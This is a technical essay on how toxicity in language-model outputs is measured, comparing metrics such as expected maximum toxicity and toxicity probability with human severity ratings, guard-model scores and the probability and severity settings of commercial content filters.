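| How the average rate of 4.2% arises | Toxicity probability with k = 25 |
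|---|---|
| Every prompt has a rate of 4.2% | 66% |
| A tenth of prompts have a rate of 42%, the rest 0% | 10% |
| 4.2% of prompts always produce toxic responses, the rest never do | 4.2% |

There is good evidence that some prompts are far more likely than others to produce toxic text. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts for which every model, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, and others ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

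For a given average rate of continuations reaching the cut-off, the toxicity probability is always lower when the rate varies between prompts. Working backwards with the formula therefore gives the smallest average rate that could have produced a result. The largest is the toxicity probability itself. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts is compatible with anywhere from 2.6% to 48% of its continuations reaching the cut-off, and its 0.88 on toxic prompts with anywhere from 8.1% to 88%.

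These limits also cast doubt on PPLM's apparent win over the other detoxification methods. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for ordinary GPT-2, so the researchers used only 10,000 prompts and generated only 10 continuations for each, although the caption of their results table gives 25 for every method. On toxic prompts, PPLM's toxicity probability of 0.49 with k = 10 implies that at least 6.5% of its continuations reached the cut-off. For further training, 0.59 with k = 25 implies at least 3.5%. If every toxic prompt had the same rate, PPLM would have produced toxic text nearly twice as often as the method it seemed to beat. Since prompts differ, either method could be better. The researchers could have settled this by using 10 continuations per prompt for every method.

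### Human ratings after detoxification

If detoxification lowers the metrics, people should also find the model's outputs less toxic. DeepMind researchers tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). In a footnote, they explain that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means the classifier is more certain that the text is toxic, not that the text is more severe.

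"Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models" tested three ways to reduce toxicity in a model with 1.4 billion parameters: removing training documents with high Perspective scores, using a second classifier to reject toxic outputs, and adding PPLM. When all three were combined, using the strictest training filter, which kept only 22% of the documents, the toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell from 0.87 to 0.08 and the expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.72 to 0.25. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.01.

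Annotators then rated 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three people rating each one. On average, their ratings fell along with Perspective's scores and gave roughly the same ranking of the versions, so the remedies did make toxic text rarer.

The highest scores were much less reliable. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, annotators judged fewer to be toxic the more strongly the researchers had detoxified the model, and after strong detoxification most were false alarms. Published examples include a description of a beer flavoured with fennel pollen, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's outputs that scored above 0.5, but in 30.2% after the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 continuations that Perspective had flagged and judged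 a third of them toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

This is a serious problem for metrics built on maximums, because as a model improves, the highest score for each prompt more often reflects a classifier error. A further fall in the metric may only mean that the model has stopped mentioning subjects that trigger false alarms. Welbl and colleagues doubt that reducing the scores further would make the outputs any less toxic to people.

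Some false alarms come from the 20-token limit, which can cut a word short and leave "ass" at the end of a harmless sentence. When the researchers allowed 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, the original model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.37, even though longer texts are more likely to contain something toxic.

The human ratings still don't show whether the remaining toxic text was milder. Annotators could answer "very toxic" or "toxic", but the researchers counted both as 1 when averaging the ratings, as Jigsaw had done with its training data. Counting the "very toxic" answers separately would have shown whether the remedies removed severe text as effectively as mild text.

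### How later work uses the metrics

Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) call this procedure the standard protocol. They repeat that a higher expected maximum means a more toxic worst case, as does *Goodtriever* (2023), which presents a detoxification method. *Aya Model* (2024), which introduces a multilingual language model, defines the metric as "the worst toxicity we have to expect to encounter" in k outputs. It also usefully warns that both metrics increase with k.

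*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to 425,000 prompts in 17 languages. It uses 10 completions of up to 512 tokens, so its results are not comparable with those from 25 completions of 20 tokens. It also calculates the average score of all completions, which doesn't systematically rise with k. If the scores are calibrated, this average is the expected share of completions that readers would call toxic.

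They tested 62 models and report mainly the average because they found similar trends in all three metrics. One of their own tables has an exception. These are the results for four of the multilingual models in the languages with the most training data available:

| Model | Average score | Share of prompts with at least one completion at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| bloomz-560m | 0.142 | 0.272 |
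| Aya101 | 0.179 | 0.340 |
| bloomz-7b1 | 0.182 | 0.342 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.264 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the highest average of the six models compared and the lowest share of prompts with a toxic completion. Either many of its completions had middling scores below the cut-off, or its toxic completions were concentrated on fewer prompts. Its completions were also much longer, averaging 524 characters compared with 96 for bloomz-560m. Jain and colleagues suspect that bloomz-560m scored low because its completions were short and poor.

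*ToViLaG* (2023), a study of models that describe or generate images, criticises expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability because both depend on k, the number of outputs sampled, and ignore how many of those outputs are toxic. A model with one toxic output in 25 can get the same result as a model with 24. The study also criticises toxicity probability for depending on the cut-off. It suggests reporting the share of all outputs above the cut-off, which solves the first two problems but still depends on the cut-off.

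*ToViLaG* then proposes a more elaborate metric, WInToRe, that needs no single cut-off. For each of many thresholds between 0 and 1, the share of outputs scoring above the threshold is subtracted from the share of inputs scoring above it. WInToRe is the average of these differences. A score of 0.7 exceeds 70% of evenly spaced thresholds, so with enough thresholds the result is the average input score minus the average output score. This is a reasonable measure of whether a model adds or removes toxicity, but it is still a difference between two probabilities. Despite these criticisms, *ToViLaG* misreads expected maximum toxicity as showing "to what extent the model is toxic".

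Research from 2025 and 2026 uses a wider mix of measures, and their names no longer identify them reliably. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as the average score across outputs, expressed as a percentage. For 25 responses that all score 0.2, that would be 20%, whereas the original metric gives 0. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses the original definition but calls it the "toxicity rate", which readers could easily mistake for the share of all outputs that are toxic. One of its comparisons uses three completions at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely words almost every time. The completions are therefore likely to be similar, so the maximum should be only slightly above the average.

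The severity interpretation also appears outside expected maximum toxicity. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) averages the scores of the 50 highest-scoring outputs and takes the result to reflect "top overall toxicity severity". *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) treats the Perspective score itself as a measure of severity.

Two other papers do not use the maximum in their main results. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) averages Detoxify's scores for 20-token continuations of the most challenging RealToxicityPrompts, and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses Detoxify to score responses to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts. RealToxicityPrompts remains a reference point for newer work, such as the replication study *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026).

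### The case for keeping the metrics

Researchers have practical reasons to use these metrics. People could not read 2.5 million continuations for every model, and reading toxic text is unpleasant. In a survey of the annotators in the DeepMind study, 30% said at least once that the task affected their well-being much more negatively than similar tasks without toxic language. Fixed prompts and a fixed procedure also let researchers compare a new model with older ones. The metrics also detect large differences. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic web text, its toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 0.96, compared with 0.59 when they used non-toxic text instead.

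The low cost is a good argument for automatic scoring but not for these two summaries, since the share of all outputs above the cut-off can be calculated from the same scores. Results are also harder to compare than they seem. Models must be tested with the same k, cut-off, output length, sampling settings and classifier version, and rescoring the same outputs with a different version can be enough to change a model's rank.

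A large difference in how often models produce toxic text allows a limited conclusion about severity. If the classifier flags only 0.1% of a model's outputs, then severe outputs that it can detect make up at most 0.1%. This limit is useful if the classifier used to flag 10% of the model's outputs. But if severe outputs already made up 0.1% before detoxification, there may be just as many afterwards. The limit also excludes veiled threats that the classifier doesn't detect.

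Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. On toxic prompts, GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3 had toxicity probabilities of 0.88 and 0.87, and both had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75. These figures don't show that the two models were equally dangerous, or even that they produced toxic text equally often.

Ratios need particular care. Suppose detoxification reduces the share of toxic outputs from 4% to 1%, with the same rate for every prompt:

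| k | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 4 times |
| 25 | 64% | 22% | 2.9 times |
| 100 | 98% | 63% | 1.6 times |

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that weakening the neurons in a model that respond most to toxic text reduced toxicity by a factor of up to 2.2. This figure comes from 25 completions of each of 5,000 RealToxicityPrompts, scored with an open classifier because Perspective "may be discontinued". Mistral-7B had the largest reduction, with its overall score falling from 0.380 to 0.173. Its toxicity fell by a factor of 1.5 for toxic prompts and 3.2 for non-toxic ones, so the overall figure depends on the mix of prompts. The paper's human evaluation found an average reduction by a factor of about two across models, which supports the general size of the effect. But "2.2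 times less toxic" does not mean that the model's toxic outputs became less than half as severe.

### What to report instead

A researcher who has already generated and scored the outputs can give a much clearer account of them by reporting:

- the share of all outputs at or above the cut-off, and the average score, separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts;
- the value of k, the cut-off, the maximum length, the sampling settings, and the classifier with its version or the date of scoring;
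- how severe people judged a random sample of the flagged outputs to be, on a graded scale.

Publishing the score of every output would help too, because others could then recalculate the metrics for any smaller k or any other cut-off.

The severity ratings can reverse a comparison. Suppose two models each write 25,000 outputs, and people read 200 flagged outputs from each:

| | Model A | Model B |
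|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 1,000 (4%) | 500 (2%) |
| Severe outputs among the 200 that people read | 10 (5%) | 60 (30%) |
| Estimated severe outputs per 1,000 outputs | 2 | 6 |

Model B produces half as many flagged outputs as model A but about three times as many severe ones. With 200 ratings per model, A's 5% is uncertain by roughly 3 percentage points either way and B's 30% by roughly 6, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

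Without such ratings, every flagged output has the same weight. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) found the same weakness in a dataset that Anthropic published for training models to be helpful and harmless. The prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers ranged from a question about alphabet soup to requests about violent crime, but they all counted equally because the dataset had no severity labels.

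Raters should also read some outputs from below the cut-off, because a remark like "Lovely wooden porch you have", which scored 0.41 in the earlier example, would not be flagged.

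## Rating severity directly and testing scores against it

Raters can judge how severe a model's outputs are by grading them on a scale, comparing them with each other or following a written rubric. A statistical model can then correct for raters who are stricter than others. Researchers need these ratings to test whether a toxicity score tracks severity.

### Graded scales

The simplest method is to offer raters more than two answers. Kumar and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All 17,280 participants lived in the United States.

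They chose five ratings per comment after a trial in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. For 78% of the comments, five ratings put the share of people who called the comment at least "moderately toxic" within 10% of its final value. Two ratings did so for only 37%. Five raters therefore estimate that share fairly well, but the trial didn't test whether they are enough to settle a comment's grade.

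The grades are ordered categories with no fixed distance between them, so a median is easier to justify than a mean. Going by the median of each comment's five ratings, 53% of the comments were not at all toxic, 39% were slightly or moderately toxic, and 8% were very or extremely toxic (1% of all comments were extremely toxic).

Kumar and colleagues also considered using the highest of the five ratings, but a single outlier often inflated it. The median, however, can miss a threat that few raters recognise. In the earlier example, only 30% of readers recognised "Lovely wooden porch you have" as a threat. If five such readers rated it, the median would reflect the threat only 16% of the time, because at least three of them would have to know the background. The highest rating would reflect it 83% of the time, because one informed rater is enough. A researcher looking for rare but grave texts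 should keep all five ratings and read any comment that one rater scored far higher than the others did.

Raters disagreed about 85% of the comments. Nearly all of the other 15% were comments that all five raters called "not at all toxic". That was the median rating for 53% of the comments, and 28% of those were unanimous, which is about 15% of the total. All five raters hardly ever agreed on a toxic grade. Unanimity is a demanding standard on a five-point scale, and a split between "very toxic" and "extremely toxic" is a small disagreement. But on 7.5% of the comments, the ratings were spread widely across the scale.

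A rater's own history also affects the grades. Other things being equal, people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, while people who had witnessed it had 0.78 times the odds. Kumar and colleagues suggest that witnesses may compare a new comment with worse ones they have seen, which would mean that different raters mean different things by "moderately toxic".

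The grades describe perceived severity, and the participants saw each comment without its conversation. The grades also don't reliably show what participants wanted done with a comment, since only 37% of the comments they rated at least slightly toxic were ones they would have preferred not to see.

### Comparisons between texts

Comparisons avoid some of these problems because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two texts is worse. Thurstone's students compared every pair of offences. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) rated 6,000 Reddit comments, which form about 18 million pairs, so it used a shortcut called best-worst scaling.

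Each participant saw four comments at a time and chose the most and the least offensive. If A is the most offensive and D the least, these two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, all except B against C. Every comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set, for a total of 48 judgements per comment. Then

score = share of judgements choosing it as most offensive − share choosing it as least offensive

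A comment that 24 judgements put at the top and 6 at the bottom scores 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

These scores run from −1 to 1 and show where a comment stands within its collection. A mild insult would score close to 1 among compliments and close to −1 among death threats. The scores therefore can't show how many comments in a collection are severe, and scores from two collections are not comparable unless some texts appear in both. Ruddit also has few extreme cases, with only 25 comments in the top tenth of the range, probably in part because Reddit's moderators had already removed comments that broke the rules.

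To check the scores, Hada and colleagues randomly divided the judgements into two halves, scored the comments from each half, and correlated the results. The average correlation over 100 repetitions was 0.88. This shows that the averages are stable, though individual raters may still disagree a lot. If two comments are equally offensive, raters will split evenly between them, which correctly gives the comments similar scores. The instructions listed many kinds of offence, from name-calling to hurtful sarcasm, and encouraged participants to follow their instincts, so this method also measures perceived severity.

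Jigsaw also used comparisons in a Kaggle competition that opened in 2021. Jigsaw explains in its task description, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, that raters saw pairs drawn from about 14,000 comments and marked the more harmful one, "each according to their own notion of toxicity". The comments came from Wikipedia's discussion pages, according to SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*. Competitors wrote programs that scored every comment, and a program earned a point whenever it gave the higher score to the comment that the rater had marked.

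No program could earn every point, because raters sometimes ordered the same pair differently. If three raters split two to one, a program could earn at most two thirds of the points for that pair. Jigsaw also warned that people often choose at random when both comments are harmless. Agreement of 70% may therefore be much closer to the maximum than it sounds.

### Raters and texts on one scale

Rasch measurement, a form of item response theory, estimates how severe each text is and how readily each rater objects, both at once. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* applied it to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The 11,143 raters answered ten graded questions about each comment, covering matters such as insult, violence and genocide. For any two neighbouring answers to a question, k − 1 and k, the model is

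log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that the rater gives answer k, and θ is the comment's position on the hate speech scale. The other terms make a high answer less likely: δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's reluctance to give high answers, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of answer k compared with the one below it.

Suppose a comment has θ = 3, and δ and τ_k add up to 1. If a rater with α = 1 gives one of the two answers, the log odds that it is the higher one are 1, which is a 73% chance. For a rater with α = 3, the chance is 27%. The model therefore predicts that these two raters will often disagree about the comment. Their different patterns of answers still point to the same θ, as long as each rater is consistent.

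The model can separate a rater's strictness from a comment's severity only if raters judge some of the same comments. Four raters therefore judged each ordinary comment. Each rater judged 20 of these, plus six comments from a shared reference set that covered the whole scale. The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of severity.

If the model fits, equal differences in θ correspond to equal changes in the log odds. The scale then has a unit, unlike toxicity scores and best-worst scores, but it has no natural zero.

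The model assumes that each rater is equally strict about every text. The readers who recognise the porch remark as a threat know something about that remark but are no stricter than other people in general, so the model would treat their high answers as noise. The model also assumes that all ten questions measure one dimension. The answers on genocide and violence correlated at 0.93, but for some pairs of questions the correlation was as low as 0.31.

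The scale reflects a theory of harm as well as raters' perceptions. The researchers planned it to run from supportive speech through bias, hostility, dehumanisation and violence to calls for genocide, which they put at the top because they consider such calls most directly connected to real-world behaviour. The scale therefore measures hate speech and may not suit other kinds of abuse. *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments 14th Place Solution* (2022), a competitor's account, describes training a model on this data. The model's rankings matched those of Jigsaw's raters on only 65.6% of pairs, and the labels did not seem to match the raters' judgements very well.

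### Written rubrics

With a rubric, researchers decide in advance what makes a text more severe. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, wrote rubrics for language models' responses on 11 topics, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons and misinformation. They drew partly on the severity levels in commercial moderation services. Seven dimensions guide the levels:

- whether the response means to educate or to harm;
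- whether it discusses, instructs or endorses;
- whether it affects individuals or groups;
- whether it is harmful in every context or only in some;
- whether it reports facts or gives opinions;
- whether it warns against the harm or supports it;
- whether it is graphic.

Level 0 is safe. The other levels for privacy invasion are, in outline:

| Level | What the response contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | News, statistics or educational discussion of privacy attacks |
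| 2 | Fictional or general accounts of how to hack or leak private data |
| 3 | Detailed instructions for invading someone's privacy, or plausible personal details such as an identity number |
| 4 | Endorsement with actionable instructions, or information that could harm a whole group |

The levels reflect a policy, and another organisation could reasonably choose a different one. Many people would rate a convincing plan to stalk one woman as more severe than a vague plan to embarrass a government department. The rubrics for all 11 topics run from "low risk" to "extreme risk", but treating level 4 profanity as equal in severity to level 4 weapons advice is also a policy choice.

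To measure agreement, six annotators labelled 200 responses, with at least three labels for each. Fleiss' kappa, which counts every disagreement equally, was 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha for ordered levels, which penalises a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 more than one between levels 3 and 4, was 0.67. The higher alpha suggests that annotators who disagreed often chose nearby levels.

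Rubrics come closest to measuring harm, because annotators using them consider what a reader could do with a text and how many people it could affect. But the annotators had only the text, and didn't find out whether the instructions in it would work or whether anybody had used them. The graphic-detail dimension is arguably closer to measuring a reader's reaction to the text.

A rubric can also mix severity with probability. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's paper on training models to give safe but useful answers, grades harm as negligible, low, moderate or high. An answer counts as negligible if the worst harm it could cause is minor, or if harm is extremely unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe could therefore get the same grade as a likely but trivial harm. The scale may be sensible for grading risk, but it would be a poor measure of severity.

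Grading severity takes more work than counting failures, but it can reveal cases that a count misses. In a test of AI agents, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) found that a defence with an attack success rate of zero still let one episode reach level 4 on a severity scale.

### Scores compared with severity across a wide range

Three of these projects also compared severity with a toxicity score or something close to it.

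The clearest comparison comes from the Kaggle competitor, who trained a model on yes-or-no toxicity labels and ranked comments by its probability of "toxic". This ranking agreed with the raters on 68% of pairs. The competitor's best single model, trained in several stages, the last of them on severity comparisons, agreed on 71.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so ranking by probability achieved more than four fifths of the better model's improvement over chance.

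The Rasch researchers found that Perspective's toxicity score correlated with their hate speech scale at 0.655. Its identity attack score correlated at only 0.423, although it sounds closer to hate speech. The correlation for their own best model was 0.843.

Kumar and colleagues found a weaker correlation, 0.39, between Perspective's score and their participants' grades. They had taken half of their comments from those scoring between 0.5 and 0.8, where people disagree most, and left out most of the harmless comments on the three sites.

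They also treated a probability as a degree when they rescaled the average grade to run from 0 to 1 and counted its distance from Perspective's score as error. The typical error rose from 0.12 for the lowest-scoring comments to 0.55 for the highest. But if all five raters call a comment "slightly toxic", its rescaled grade is 0.25, while the share who find it at least slightly toxic is 1. A score of 1 would match that share exactly but still count as an error of 0.75. Some of the errors were real. Perspective gave 0.83 to an enthusiastic compliment that began with a swear word, although every rater called it not at all toxic.

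### Why harmless texts inflate the correlation

Correlations across a wide range can be high even if a score contains no information about how severe harmful texts are. Suppose 40 harmful texts are divided equally between severity levels 1 to 4, and they all score about 0.95, with small random differences that have nothing to do with severity. Now add harmless texts, with a severity of 0 and a score of about 0.05:

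| Harmless texts added | Correlation between score and severity | Pairs of unequal severity in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 40 | 0.85 | 86% |
| 360 | 0.90 | 98% |

The score provides no new information about the harmful texts. It only separates them from the harmless ones, and the more harmless texts there are, the more this easy distinction determines the result.

A smaller effect of the same kind appears in Ruddit. Hada and colleagues trained models to predict the offensiveness scores, and the best one achieved a correlation of 0.886 on the full collection. When they kept only the 5,151 comments with scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the correlation fell to 0.781, even though the mean squared error improved slightly, from 0.025 to 0.022. The predictions were no less accurate, but the scores varied less, so Hada and colleagues warn that the two correlations are not directly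 comparable.

The wide-range correlation is the right figure for a forum that wants to separate abuse from ordinary conversation. For anyone who reads 0.95 as worse than 0.85, the relevant question is whether the score ranks texts that are already known to be harmful. The test has four steps:

1. Ask people to pick out the harmful texts. If the researcher uses the score for this, the test will leave out the harmful texts that the classifier missed.
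2. Have several other people rate the severity of those texts without seeing the scores.
3. Take pairs of texts with clearly different severity, and count how often the more severe one has the higher score. A rank correlation can summarise the same information, but with 100 texts, chance alone can produce a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction.
4. Check how reliable the ratings are within the harmful group. A score's correlation with the ratings cannot be expected to exceed the square root of their reliability, so with a reliability of 0.64 the limit is 0.8.

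The fourth step needs its own calculation because harmless texts inflate reliability too. Ruddit's reliability of 0.88 covers comments ranging from supportive to vicious, and it would probably be lower for the offensive comments alone.

### Guard models tested on harmful responses

Yin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on guard models. They had language models rewrite harmful answers to fit each of the four levels, and human annotators checked the results. The test set has 988 responses. This is the percentage that each model flagged as unsafe at each level:

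| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| MD-Judge | 17.2 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

Every model flagged far more responses at level 3 than at level 1, so their verdicts carry information about severity. For most models, the detection rate barely changed between levels 3 and 4. Llama Guard 3's drop from 77% to 75% is small enough to be chance, but the lack of any clear rise is striking because level 4 responses are supposed to be the most dangerous.

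The low rates at level 1 are not necessarily failures. Level 1 for weapons includes mentions of toy weapons, which few policies would count as unsafe. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that level 1 may count as safe under other policies, and they left it out of BingoGuard's training for the safe-or-unsafe decision.

They then looked at the probability each model gave to the answer "unsafe". For Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, the average probability did not rise steadily with severity. BingoGuard's average followed severity more closely, but both Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard averaged above 0.9 at every level. These averages presumably cover only the responses that each model flagged, because Llama Guard 3 left about 90% of level 1 responses unflagged. If each of those had a probability below 0.5, the average for all of level 1 could not exceed 0.55.

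The two results are compatible. Across the whole range from mild to grave, more severe responses are more likely to be flagged, but among flagged responses, the size of the probability is a poor indicator of severity.

Yin and colleagues also compared responses to the same query. For 279 queries with more than one response, they checked whether the order of the "unsafe" probabilities matched the order of severity:

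| Model | Queries with a mismatch | Share of the 279 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 56 | 20% |
| MD-Judge | 70 | 25% |
| BingoGuard, safe-or-unsafe output | 80 | 29% |

All three models did better than chance. Random scores would produce a mismatch for half of the queries with two responses and five out of six with three. So the probabilities contain some severity information here too, as expected when the responses can range from level 1 to level 4. But a moderator who used them to decide which response was worse would still be wrong on at least a fifth of the queries. BingoGuard had the most mismatches even though its averages followed the levels most closely, so averages that rise with severity are not enough to show that a score ranks individual texts correctly.

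One reason for the poor results at the top is that guard models are overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with a confidence of 90 to 100%. A guard model's probability comes from d, the difference between its internal scores for "unsafe" and "safe":

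probability of "unsafe" = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Increasing d from 5 to 10 raises the probability by only 0.007, from 0.993 to almost 1. This brings the most confident scores closer together but doesn't change their order, so it can't explain the wrong orderings. Yin and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training objective, which rewards a model for choosing the right label regardless of severity.

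Better calibration wouldn't solve this. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used temperature scaling to reduce the calibration error of six general-purpose language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Temperature scaling divides d by a constant, so it doesn't change the order of each model's confidence scores.

### Models that predict severity

A model can learn to predict severity if its training data contains severity labels. Yin and colleagues trained BingoGuard to choose a level from 0 to 4 as well as to label responses safe or unsafe. They measured its success with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each level and averages the results, with 100 as a perfect result:

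| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o, five examples in the prompt | 54.3 |
| BingoGuard trained on severity alone | 69.3 |
| BingoGuard trained on both tasks | 78.4 |

BingoGuard's severity output did about as well at level 4 as at level 3, with F1 scores of 80.9 and 81.5. The text of the responses therefore contains information about severity at the top of the range that the "unsafe" probability does not reflect. Training needed only 2,600 responses with severity labels, and adding the severity task barely affected how well the model detected unsafe responses.

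The comparison with GPT-4o probably makes BingoGuard look better than it is. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned separate generators for each level on the same kind of rewritten answers that make up the test set, then used them to produce most of the training responses. BingoGuard may have learned to recognise each level's writing style, an advantage that GPT-4o didn't have and that wouldn't carry over to real conversations. GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 also date from 2024, and current models could do considerably better. The annotators' alpha of 0.67 makes every figure somewhat uncertain, because a model can lose points for choosing a level that a reasonable annotator would also have chosen.

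Newer guard models offer finer grades. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents one that scores the risk of each response from 0 to 100, in five bands from negligible to extreme. Its instructions describe the top band as "extreme risk / severe violation", so it is unclear how much a high score reflects the probability of harm and how much its severity. A model's severity grade predicts how raters would judge a text under a particular policy, so it needs the same test as a toxicity score, using only harmful texts.

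New benchmarks don't always allow that test. *Safety-Flag* compares general-purpose models and guard models on seven older safety benchmarks, but reduces every label to "flag" or "do not flag". For ToxiGen, one of the seven, which has human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5, Hu turned ratings of 4 and 5 into "flag" and 1 and 2 into "do not flag", and dropped the statements rated 3. Hu also published every model's confidence on every item, so a researcher could match these with the original ratings of the 100 or so toxic statements and check whether the models were more confident about the most toxic ones. The range from 4 to 5 is narrow, but people made the ratings before any of these models existed, and the test would take very little work.

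## Using probability and severity together in filters and training rewards

A filter that estimates both how likely a text is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be needs a rule for combining the two estimates. Most commercial filters avoid this problem by reporting only one of them. Google has one service that does this and another that reports both.

### Google's two services

Google's Gemini API, which gives developers access to its Gemini models, has optional filters for categories such as harassment and hate speech. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the API rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and blocks content based on this probability, not on the severity of the harm. The "Block few" setting blocks only content with a high probability of being unsafe, "Block some" also blocks medium-probability content, and "Block most" also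 blocks low-probability content.

Google illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, although a developer might consider the second more severe. In that case, the "Block few" setting could block the first sentence and allow the second. No setting could block only the second, because any threshold low enough to block it would also block the first.

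Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, gives each response two scores per category. Google's *Safety and content filters* defines the probability score as the likelihood that the response is associated with the harm, and the severity score as the magnitude of how harmful it might be. Developers can choose between two blocking methods. PROBABILITY uses the probability score alone. SEVERITY, despite its name, uses both scores and blocks a response if either one reaches the chosen level. With the threshold set to block only HIGH, the methods work like this:

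| Text | Probability | Severity | PROBABILITY method | SEVERITY method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious mild insult | HIGH | LOW | blocks | blocks |
| Possible grave threat | LOW | HIGH | allows | blocks |
| Probable bullying | MEDIUM | MEDIUM | allows | allows |

At the same threshold, the SEVERITY method blocks everything that the PROBABILITY method blocks, and sometimes more, such as a grave threat with a low probability score. Switching to it therefore won't help a developer whose filter blocks too many mild insults. To apply any other rule, the developer has to work with the scores directly. Google's BLOCK_NONE setting returns the scores without blocking anything, but Google restricts who can use it. Filters set in the Google Cloud console, a web page, can use only the probability scores.

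Google's documentation gives two different defaults for when a developer doesn't choose a method. The July 2026 version of the guide lists SEVERITY as the default. The June version made an exception for models older than Gemini 1.5, which used PROBABILITY. But *SafetySetting*, Google's technical reference for the same setting, lists the probability score as the default. A banner on that page warns that Google no longer updates it, but this may not explain the difference, because a copy from August 2026 still lists the same default.

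The guide is also inconsistent about the default threshold. One passage gives OFF for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, while another gives "medium and above". Developers should therefore set both the method and the threshold explicitly. With the filter off, Google Cloud returns no scores.

One of Google's own reference pages presents probability as severity. Google's *Enum SafetyRating.HarmProbability (1.47.0)*, for Java programmers, describes a HIGH probability as "High level of harm". Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference*, for app developers, states that the same rating "does not indicate the severity of harm". A programmer who read only the Java page could easily report these probabilities as severity.

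A score of 0 doesn't always mean that the text is safe. React Native Firebase, a toolkit for mobile apps, supports the numerical probability score only through Google Cloud. With the ordinary Gemini API, the field defaults to 0 because no score is available.

### Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's filter, rates the severity of text from 0 to 7 in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the level reflects how bad it would be to show people the text, and each level has a written description and an example. "Some people just need to be slapped" is level 3 for violence, while a plan to bomb a hospital is level 7. The guide doesn't describe a probability to accompany the level, so a text the classifier confidently places at level 6 looks the same as one it only just places there.

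Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, shows developers four severity levels instead of eight. Microsoft's *content filter severity levels* gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low severity in the hate category. A toxicity classifier could well give that sentence a score near 1, since most readers would object to it. Both results would be correct, because the classifier's score estimates how likely readers are to find the sentence toxic, while the severity level rates how harmful it is.

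Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, filters on probability. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes four levels of confidence, and a statement classified as hate with HIGH confidence is highly likely to be hateful. The developer sets a filter strength, and a higher strength blocks content at lower levels of confidence. A High setting therefore has opposite effects in Amazon's and Microsoft's services. In Bedrock, a High filter strength blocks everything from low confidence upwards, while a High threshold in Microsoft's Foundry flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's own table confusingly calls that threshold the "most restrictive setting", although it flags the least.

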